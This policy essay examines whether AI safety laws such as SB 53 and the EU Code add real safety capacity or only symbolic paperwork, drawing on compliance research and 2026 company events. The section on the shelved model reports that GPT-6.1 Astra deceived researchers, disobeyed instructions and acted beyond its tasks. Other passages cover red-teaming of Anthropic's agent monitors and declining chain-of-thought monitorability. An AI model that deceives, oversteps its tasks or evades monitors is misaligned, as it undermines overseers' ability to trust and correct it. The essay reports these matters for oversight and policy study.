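A company can also comply honestly with a weak rule. If its framework sets the threshold for dangerous biological help far too high, a dangerous model can pass even when evaluators test carefully and leaders take the result seriously. More diligence won't fix this, so staff have to get the threshold changed.

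An employee can often find out whether an assessment could affect a launch by asking, before the tests start, what result would delay the launch and who would order the delay. If nobody can answer, the assessment is probably paperwork. The company's past record is a less reliable guide, because if no assessment has changed a launch in two years, leaders may be ignoring the results or the models may have passed.

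### How it happens

Compliance can turn into paperwork even when no executive is cynical about it. It can begin with a sensible decision to put lawyers in charge of the filings, since they know the deadlines and the risks of careless wording. The lawyers might interview the evaluators at length for the first report, but by the fourth they have a template and ask only for new numbers. If an evaluator has noticed an unfamiliar danger, the template has no place for it.

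Managers also want to know whether the work is going well, and filings are easy to count. They can tell the board that all twelve reports due were filed on time, but nobody has a comparable figure for how well the company understands its model's hacking ability. So an evaluator who delays a report for two weeks to investigate an odd result will look like the person causing problems.

Written, dated warnings give safety staff leverage, but they also worry the company's lawyers. An evaluator who writes one may get an uncomfortable call from the legal department. Next time, the evaluator may raise the problem only in conversation, or write that the team "found no evidence of serious help with pathogens", which would be true even if the test was too short to find any. If bad news disappears from the files this way, executives who read only the files will conclude that the models are getting safer.

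The legal minimum can also become the most a company will fund. If a team used to spend 30 working days on an evaluation, the finance department may now point to the Code's 20-day minimum, which was meant to protect rushed teams, and ask why the team needs the other ten. The team could then lose a third of its evaluation time.

### How employers shaped discrimination law

The best-known account of this process comes from American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but didn't define it, so employers had to work out what compliance meant. In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990), the sociologist of law Lauren Edelman traced changes in the personnel practices of 52 organisations. She found that the civil rights laws of the 1960s helped spread formal protections for workers by making arbitrary treatment look illegitimate. So even a vague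 law changed how organisations were run. But the study measured whether organisations adopted procedures, and a grievance procedure doesn't protect workers if it rejects every grievance.

In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman explained how such procedures can replace the law's purpose. Personnel managers and lawyers treat a vague law as a risk of lawsuits, and respond with policies, complaint procedures and diversity offices. They exchange ideas with their counterparts at other companies, so the same structures spread. Eventually judges treat the structures as evidence that an employer didn't discriminate, even if the diversity officer has no power.

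In *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) tested the last step on a representative sample of federal court opinions from the first 35 years after the Civil Rights Act. Employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on the existence of these structures without examining whether they worked. A statistical analysis of written opinions can't fully rule out that some of those employers had stronger cases anyway.

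One reviewer of Edelman's book identified three conditions that encourage symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and legal professionals who interpret the law for the company. AI safety law meets all three. The Code relies heavily on the word "appropriate", nobody can count the catastrophes a company has prevented, and general counsels interpret the rules. The Code also has its own version of judicial deference, because a company that copies its template for dividing responsibility is presumed to comply.

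The comparison is weaker on enforcement. American judges hear discrimination cases against a huge number of employers and can't study every personnel department. The AI Office supervises relatively few companies and can demand the test data from each. If it checks, it has a much better chance than a judge of finding out whether a structure works.

### Privacy staff and their checklists

Law professor Ari Waldman found a similar process in technology companies, including some that now build frontier models. Waldman conducted 125 interviews over four years, according to Paul Ohm's 2022 review in Jotwell, a journal of legal book reviews. Several interviewees in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) described privacy reviews as checklists. A former Google employee recalled a manager announcing that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead".

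Outside assessment didn't necessarily help. A settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required Google to hire an independent assessor to report on its privacy programme. Waldman read the redacted 2012 report and found that the assessor had relied almost entirely on Google's own statements to judge its privacy controls effective.

In *Industry Unbound* (2021), Waldman writes that most of the privacy staff he met were sincere and that many worked hard for users. He blames the way management organised their work. Companies moved money away from privacy, isolated privacy departments and put advocates under managers who stifled them. Employees who spent their days on narrow compliance tasks gradually came to see those tasks as privacy protection.

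One of Waldman's criticisms applies to safety staff who use the law as leverage. Privacy professionals often presented the law to executives as a risk to the company, such as a fine or a lawsuit, when its purpose was to reduce risks to users. Waldman concedes that this got executives' attention and gave privacy staff more influence. But if a team wins its budget by promising to keep the company out of court, managers may later judge it by that standard alone. A safety team can reduce this danger by describing the possible harm in the same memo that cites the law, so that managers don't assume legal compliance is enough.

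Waldman recruited some interviewees through conferences and referrals, and interviews can't show what companies would have done without privacy laws. The incentives in privacy and AI safety also differ. Many technology companies earn money directly from personal data, so strong privacy protection threatens their main business. An AI company earns almost nothing from a model's ability to help with pathogens. If it cuts corners, it does so more to avoid delay and save computing power. Those motives may be easier to overcome when a fix takes little of either.

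### The Nimrod's safety case

Paper compliance is most dangerous when people trust a document that has missed the hazard. On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, said in a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that fuel had leaked and ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

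The Nimrod had a safety case, which is a written, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew it up, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. Extracts in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* show that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

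The 2009 review found that the safety case was full of errors and missed the key dangers. The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. As a result, preparing the safety case became "essentially a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise", according to a passage of the review quoted by Aerossurance, an aviation safety consultancy. Haddon-Cave concluded that a carefully prepared safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

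An inquiry into one crash can't show how often safety cases fail, because nobody investigates the flights that land safely, and other safety cases may have caught similar hazards. But AI companies could easily make the same mistake in reasoning. A Model Report under the Code also has to justify accepting a risk, and a company that does so by saying its last model caused no trouble is repeating the Nimrod argument with a much shorter safety record to support it. AI evaluators also have a harder task in one respect, because they may not know what kind of fault to look for in a new model, whereas an engineer could have found the Nimrod's hot pipe by inspecting the aircraft.

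### When plans and officers made a difference

Bamberger and Mulligan, whose interviews suggested that a weak American privacy law could still matter, later extended their work to Europe. In *The Modern Privacy Function*, they report almost a hundred interviews in five countries. They told the privacy scholar Daniel Solove that they spoke to privacy officers, to engineers and others at the same companies, and to regulators.

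Their result seems to contradict Edelman's. According to the publisher's summary of their book, *Privacy on the Ground*, companies in Germany and the United States had the strongest privacy practices, although the rules there were more ambiguous. In France and Spain, where the rules were more detailed, companies leaned towards compliance processes. Privacy officers also had the most power in Germany and the United States.

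The two findings can both be true if the effect of a vague law depends on who interprets it. A powerful privacy officer who fears a scandal can use ambiguity to ask for more than the minimum, while a weak one has to accept the finance department's interpretation. German law also required many companies to appoint a data protection officer who reported directly to top management and was difficult to dismiss. Still, the interviewees were again leaders in their field, and a comparison of five countries can't separate the effect of vague rules from the countries' other differences. At most, the study suggests that even a precise framework needs someone with authority to back it, not that vague frameworks are good for safety staff.

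The strongest quantitative evidence for planning laws comes from pollution control. Coglianese and Nash (2006) use the term "management-based strategies" for rules that make companies assess their own risks and write plans, but don't prescribe a technology or a level of performance. SB 53 works in much the same way. In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted such rules for toxic chemicals. Each plant had to review its processes and develop its own goals and procedures for reducing pollution, but the rules didn't set strict limits, as the US Environmental Protection Agency notes.

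In *Are management-based regulations effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear studied the effect of these laws using several years of data from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without them. Plants subject to a planning law had larger falls in total toxic releases and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by using less of a chemical. This is evidence that compulsory planning can change what a company does, even if the company writes the plan.

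However, the plants reported their own releases, so part of the improvement could reflect changes in reporting. Another study of pollution plans, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower the reported figures, depending on whether regulators can verify them.

AI companies also have no measure of progress comparable to pounds of toxic waste. A plant manager can see whether last year's plan reduced emissions and try something else if it didn't. A safety team may write an excellent plan to prevent loss of control but have no reliable way to measure its effect. Planning could still help AI companies if it reveals easy precautions nobody had thought about, such as keeping agent logs for longer or cutting off a test environment's internet access.

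*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when companies act on their promises to regulate themselves, using data on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were much less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement.

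This is probably the closest comparison to SB 53, because a safety framework is also a set of promises a company writes for itself. The main difference is that environmental inspectors knew how to measure pollution and had visited factories for decades, while few officials have comparable experience examining AI companies.

### Why the results differ

Inspection is the clearest difference between the hopeful and the discouraging cases. The facilities Short and Toffel studied kept more of their promises under close surveillance, while Google's assessor could rely on the company's description of itself. California has no routine inspections under SB 53. The Attorney General can bring a frightening lawsuit after something goes wrong, but if AI companies behave like those facilities, a modest chance of inspection every year might do more to make them keep their promises. The AI Office has the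 power to check on companies, but it has had little time to show how often it will.

Outside scrutiny works only if the reviewers examine the evidence. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, and 14 people still died. Illinois's annual audits look promising because the auditors will be able to see unredacted material. But an auditor who only confirms that a company has written an assessment would repeat the mistake of Google's assessor. Safety staff could ask their company to let the auditor rerun a small sample of tests or interview evaluators without a manager in the room.

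Whether compliance turns into paperwork also depends on the responsible officer's position in the company. Bamberger and Mulligan found strong privacy practices where privacy officers had power, while Waldman described sincere employees whom management had isolated. A chief risk officer who can see internal test results, speak to the board and challenge a launch has a reasonable chance of using a report to influence a decision, but a compliance manager who receives the results after the launch date is final can do little more than file them.

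These studies all cover fields where products change more slowly than in AI. A factory can spend a year carrying out its pollution plan, but a safety team may have to assess several new models in that time. Even well-meaning companies could slide into paper compliance because their evaluators run out of time.

### A year of filings for a team of ten

An illustrative budget shows how this could happen. Ten people who each work 220 days a year have 2,200 working days between them. Their company sells in California and the EU and has signed the Code. The laws and the Code determine how often the filings are due, but the working times below are invented:

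- Building new tests, monitoring internal agents and handling incidents take 800 days a year.
- The yearly framework review takes 60 days.
- Each quarterly summary of risks from internal use takes 15 days, or 60 a year.
- Each six-monthly update to the EU report on the company's best model takes 40 days, or 80 a year.
- Each release needs 60 days for its California and EU reports, plus 100 days of testing, with five people working for 20 days.

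The regular filings take 200 days. After those and the team's other work, 1,200 days remain for releases. Each release needs 160 days, so the team can properly handle at most seven.

The team then has to cut some of its work, probably testing, because thin testing is often harder to notice than a late report. At nine releases, the team spends 740 days on filings and 660 on testing. At 20 releases, the filings would leave no time for testing.

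The team can save a lot of work by writing one thorough test report for each model and reusing its results in every filing. Suppose this cuts the writing for each release from 60 days to 20, each quarterly summary from 15 to 5, and each six-monthly update from 40 to 20. The regular filings then take 120 days a year, including the framework review, which still takes 60. The team can now fully test ten models a year.

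| Releases a year | Days on filings, written separately | Testing days per model | Days on filings, with reuse | Testing days per model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 440 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 8 | 680 | 90 | 280 | 100 |
| 12 | 920 | 40 | 360 | 87 |
| 16 | 1,160 | 15 | 440 | 60 |

Only models that need a new report count as releases here, so a busy company saves time on writing and testing whenever it calls a model a minor update.

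A team can safely reuse this month's results for a model in four different documents. But if it copies last year's conclusion into a report on a new model, it is assuming that the new model is safe, and careful formatting won't reveal the mistake. The evaluators should write new findings for each model, even if someone else assembles the filings.

The budget can also support a request for staff. At 12 releases, a team that writes every filing separately is 720 days short of full testing, so it needs more than three extra people. A team that reuses its test reports is 160 days short. Its lead can ask for one new evaluator and show the chief risk officer which tests the company will have to cut without one.

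## What compliance has changed inside AI companies so far

A company would show that it has gained safety capacity since the laws took effect if it had hired more evaluators, given them more computing power or tested its models for longer. It would also show this if it had delayed or cancelled a launch because of a test result, or given someone outside the product department the power to stop one. Longer reports, new job titles and new policies don't show added capacity unless they lead to one of these changes.

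### Staff, computing power and testing time

Figures on staff, computing power and testing time would be the most direct evidence of change, but none of the laws requires companies to publish them. Signatories to the Code must tell the AI Office what resources their evaluators had, but outsiders don't see those reports. Figures do occasionally become public, as in late 2025, when the Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, had 20 to 30 technical employees on its safety teams. A single figure can't show whether the teams have grown or shrunk.

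Release dates give a rough clue about testing time. Gangwar reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, launched two more GPT-6 models later that month, and planned another for October. The Code's 20-day minimum for most evaluations is about four weeks of work. OpenAI can test several models at once, and a smaller version of an accepted model may need less work. Still, a schedule like this leaves a team little extra time if it finds something odd during testing.

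### Who can stop a release

Published frameworks give some information about who decides on a launch. The Future of Life Institute compared them in late 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and again in June 2026.

| Company | Late 2025 | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, whose decision then went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and trust must approve the risk report only in some cases |
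| OpenAI | Company leadership; a board committee could reverse the decision | Company leadership |
| Google DeepMind | Named safety councils, in an older version of its framework | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Meta | An undefined "leadership team" | Chief AI Officer |
| xAI | Not defined | Not defined |

The companies' public documents show little sign that safety staff gained formal power in SB 53's first six months. Only Meta's became clearly more specific. Anthropic's board and trust seem to have a smaller formal role than before, and Google DeepMind's framework no longer names the bodies that decide. OpenAI's policy gives a board committee the power to reverse a launch, but SB 53 can't have created that power because the policy dates from April 2025.

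### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Gangwar's summary, that the model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks.

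OpenAI gave up a launch it wanted after its staff tested the model and got bad results, which is strong evidence of real capacity. The company had expected the model to be much better at working without human help.

It's much harder to tell whether the law played a part. OpenAI cited its own standards. California sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release, as Moses points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), so SB 53 didn't directly forbid the launch. But OpenAI's binding framework commits it not to release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. If it had launched the model, it would have had to publish summaries of its risk assessments and defend them to the AI Office, while the Attorney General was already investigating it over the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's lawyers therefore had good reason to side with the testers, but only people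 inside the company know whether they did.

Another, simpler explanation is commercial. Customers don't want an agent that lies about its work and opens apps without permission, so OpenAI might have shelved the model even without any safety law.

OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only a few weeks earlier, under the same laws and during the same investigation, even though it rated the model Critical for cybersecurity. The different outcome for GPT-6.1 Astra therefore probably came from its test results. OpenAI seems to have had a limit for deception and unauthorised actions that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded. This comparison can't show whether OpenAI would have set that limit, or kept to it, without the law. The company launched a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*.

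In two other cases in 2026, the US government clearly did change a launch, but it didn't use any of these laws. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the government asked for time to assess the model's capabilities. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over concerns about their hacking ability.

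### The departure of the man who wrote the safety reports

Five days after OpenAI shelved the model, David Robinson announced his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic. Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next without taking enough care.

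Robinson called OpenAI's culture "broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that its habit of releasing models and then fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the models become more capable. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reported that he wanted safeguards closer to those of the nuclear industry. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices and, according to Digital Market Reports, that it slows down when necessary. It could point to GPT-6.1 Astra as a recent example.

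Robinson was in charge of OpenAI's system cards, where the company publishes much of what SB 53 requires. If he thought the company moved too fast to be careful, then a steady supply of reports is weak evidence of safety, and his criticism fits the pattern of paper compliance.

But Robinson is one person who left unhappy, and he wrote some of those reports before SB 53 took effect. His essay also criticises the culture more than any particular report. A company can rush most of its launches and still cancel one when the results are bad enough, so Robinson and OpenAI may both be describing the company accurately.

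He doesn't blame a missing rule, which weakens the case that the law will fix the problem. The Code's measure on risk culture is one of its weakest, and SB 53 has no equivalent. A safety employee at OpenAI can cite the law to get a missing assessment written, but would struggle to use it to slow the whole release schedule.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

In 2026 outside researchers began to examine AI companies from within. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first two attempts. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved or directly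 access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

The companies then agreed to go further. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff employee-like access starting in October. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

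This is new capacity because it puts more skilled people in a position to find problems. The March pilot had already found some, and it went beyond the companies' written commitments. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic and Google DeepMind as committing to external evaluation only "as appropriate", and OpenAI only "when available and feasible".

No law in force requires this kind of access. The Code requires independent external evaluation of models, but a company can arrange that without letting anyone into its offices or internal systems. Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the company's commitment as unilateral. The companies may still have had future legislation in mind, because California was considering whether to require embedded verifiers, and a company that already has some can try to shape the rules.

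An embedded assessor could also give safety staff a new person to tell about a problem. SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic risk to certain people, but its list doesn't include embedded assessors. Staff could ask the company to promise in writing not to punish anyone for speaking openly to the assessors.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's access led to a correction in November. Anthropic had published a risk report in August that discussed how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and METR concluded in its review that the report understated the acceleration. In a separate assessment based on internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted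 most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

Five days after METR published that estimate, Anthropic said it had reached the threshold its safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. The timing suggests that METR's work contributed, but Anthropic said it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

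METR's review of one report shows that even a company that publishes a great deal can get an important judgment wrong in its own favour, and that outsiders with good access can find the mistake. METR would have had much more trouble finding it from the published report alone. But a single review can't establish Moses's broader claim that companies' own risk reports consistently underestimate threats.

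SB 53 would have been of limited use here, because faster research isn't itself a catastrophic risk under the statute, and Anthropic could have invoked the good-faith exception. The correction depended on access that Anthropic chose to give METR. Anthropic deserves credit for that, since a company that wanted to hide the acceleration could have kept METR out.

### Did the frameworks get better or worse?

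*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) contains the most detailed comparison of frameworks before and after SB 53. Zhu divided successive versions of seven companies' frameworks into individual commitments, then recorded whether each commitment in an older version was kept, strengthened, weakened, moved or dropped in the next. Zhu also checked whether a reader would have learned of each change from the company's own explanation.

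About 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to a less binding place. The share was 78% for revisions before 1 January 2026 and 72% afterwards. Companies' explanations left out 60% of material changes before that date and 67% afterwards, so they didn't clearly become more complete. Zhu warns that there are too few revisions to support a causal claim.

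The pooled figures hide large differences between companies. The table shows Zhu's results for the revisions completed in 2026.

| Company | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Material changes its explanation didn't fully identify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
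| Naver | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI | 24 | 10 | 10 | No explanation published |

Meta added by far the most to its framework, which had been vague, while Anthropic weakened its unusually demanding framework the most. This is roughly what one would expect if a legal minimum leads companies below it to do more and gives those above it less reason to stay there. It could also happen without any law, because a company with few commitments has little to remove. Meta also reorganised its AI work in 2025, so its new text may partly reflect the change in management.

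xAI's row raises a legal question, because SB 53 makes large frontier developers justify material changes publicly. Zhu counted 44 material changes between xAI's December 2025 and June 2026 versions and found no public account of them. Zhu's definition applies to single commitments and the statute's to the whole framework, so the two could differ. But an xAI employee could reasonably ask the legal department where the justification is.

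Claude models did much of the coding in Zhu's study, and no other person coded the texts independently of Zhu. The coders agreed well on the direction of changes but less well on whether a company had fully announced them.

A bigger problem with using the results to judge SB 53 is that Zhu measured Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary policies, while the law binds each company through a separate compliance document. When Anthropic moved its security-audit commitments from its voluntary policy to its compliance framework, Zhu counted this as a relocation, in the same group as weakened commitments, even though the move may have made them easier for California to enforce. Outsiders can't check how the rest of the compliance framework developed, because Anthropic published four versions between December 2025 and July 2026 and withdrew the first three.

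A small edit by Google DeepMind made one of its definitions harder for staff to invoke. The company had defined a dangerous level of AI-driven research as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". It later replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates", while announcing that it had sharpened its definitions. A researcher who measured a doubling could previously point to the number, but now has to argue about what "substantially" means.

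### Model reports and company ratings

Reports on individual models have improved in at least one way. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examined how Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI report whether people can catch a model misbehaving by reading its written reasoning. According to the paper, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first from any developer to report, as part of a standard release, how much that reasoning helps a monitor. OpenAI later disclosed that GPT-6 Astra had become notably harder to monitor in this way. Google DeepMind published detailed results for Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic published similar measures but defined them differently, which makes the companies hard to compare.

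This is a bigger change than adding pages to a report, because someone had to design and run new tests, and OpenAI published a result that made its own model look worse. None of the laws names this kind of test. SB 53 may have encouraged companies to publish the results, but researchers had been asking for them anyway.

Company ratings are less useful for judging the laws. Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) reported that seven independent experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index. Anthropic, which had led the previous ranking, came first in five of six areas. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported that the industry as a whole still did badly on existential threats. Rankings are relative, so Anthropic could stay in first place while weakening its framework, as long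 as the others remained behind it.

In a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. On this view, the law could succeed even if companies added no evaluators, provided officials learn enough from the reports it requires to write better rules. That would help safety staff eventually, but it wouldn't get them more computing power this year.

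### Why it is hard to credit the law

Several other pressures on AI companies grew in the same months. The attack on Hugging Face became public in July. In September an Anthropic researcher's resignation led the Wall Street Journal's homepage, and dozens of politicians called for new rules (Thompson, *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, 2026). In October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over alleged harm to minors, and a federal task force on advanced AI held its first meeting (Hashim and Irwin, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, 2026). Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and it announced in a securities filing that it had reached its research threshold. Companies have strong legal reasons to tell investors about serious risks in such filings.

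Any of these could explain why a company tested more carefully in the autumn. They also affect one another. Suppose a chief executive approves more monitoring after the July attack because customers are worried. The safety team gets what it needs quickly because SB 53 had already made the company list its monitoring gaps. If a reporter asked why monitoring had increased, the chief executive would probably mention only the attack.

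One way to separate the causes is to compare companies that the laws treat differently. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine companies on how well they disclose changes to models after release. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, scored lowest with 8 points, while OpenAI, which signed it, scored 23. The average was 16.4, or 44% of the maximum. The gap between Meta and OpenAI may not be an effect of the Code, because a company that dislikes disclosure is likely both to refuse to sign and to disclose little. Meta also added more commitments to its framework in 2026 than any other company, despite not signing.

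Naver, a South Korean company, is probably not subject to SB 53 because it is unlikely to have trained a large enough model. About 73% of the 15 changes to its existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them, almost the same as the 72% for all the companies that revised their frameworks in 2026. If SB 53 discouraged weakening, Naver's share should be higher. But one company's changes are too few to show whether it did, and only a summary of Naver's earlier framework survives.

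Comparing regions is also difficult. Lidiard and colleagues note in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) that companies have sometimes released models late in the EU and the UK, or not at all. A late European launch might mean that a company needed more time for safety tests, or only that its lawyers needed more time for the paperwork. If Americans were already using the same model, the delay did little to reduce the risk.

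SB 53's computing threshold may offer a better comparison, because Anthropic released Claude models on both sides of it in 2026. If the company keeps testing and reporting on the models below the threshold as thoroughly as those above it, the law probably isn't the reason for the work. If reports on the smaller models become less detailed over the next few years while the required ones stay detailed, the law is probably maintaining the standard.

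### Did the laws only codify existing practice?

The leading companies were already doing much of what SB 53 requires before it took effect. The Future of Life Institute's late-2025 comparison describes system cards for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reported capability tests and explained how the company had reached its decision. Critics can therefore argue that the laws changed little at those companies except the legal status of documents they were already writing.

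The usual reply is that companies can drop a voluntary practice when it becomes expensive. The American Enterprise Institute argues that mandated transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. The worry is reasonable, since Zhu cites research showing that developers' transparency improved early on and then fell. A safety team that relied on goodwill in 2025 might face a new chief executive in 2027 who wants shorter reports and fewer tests. Under SB 53, that executive can't simply stop publishing risk assessments for the largest models.

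So far the evidence supports only a limited version of this reply. SB 53 stops a large frontier developer from abandoning its framework altogether, but lets the developer weaken almost any promise in it. Companies kept weakening their published policies in 2026 and often didn't say clearly what they had changed. Zhu proposes requiring them to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the old text would be enough. Anthropic already publishes one for most of its revisions, but didn't for the 2026 revision that weakened 56 commitments.

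Safety staff can ask their company to include such a list with every revision of its framework, without waiting for legislators to adopt the idea. They can also ask that the people who run the tests read the list before the company approves the new version. A biosecurity evaluator who sees that a minimum testing period has been dropped can then object while the old promise still binds the company.
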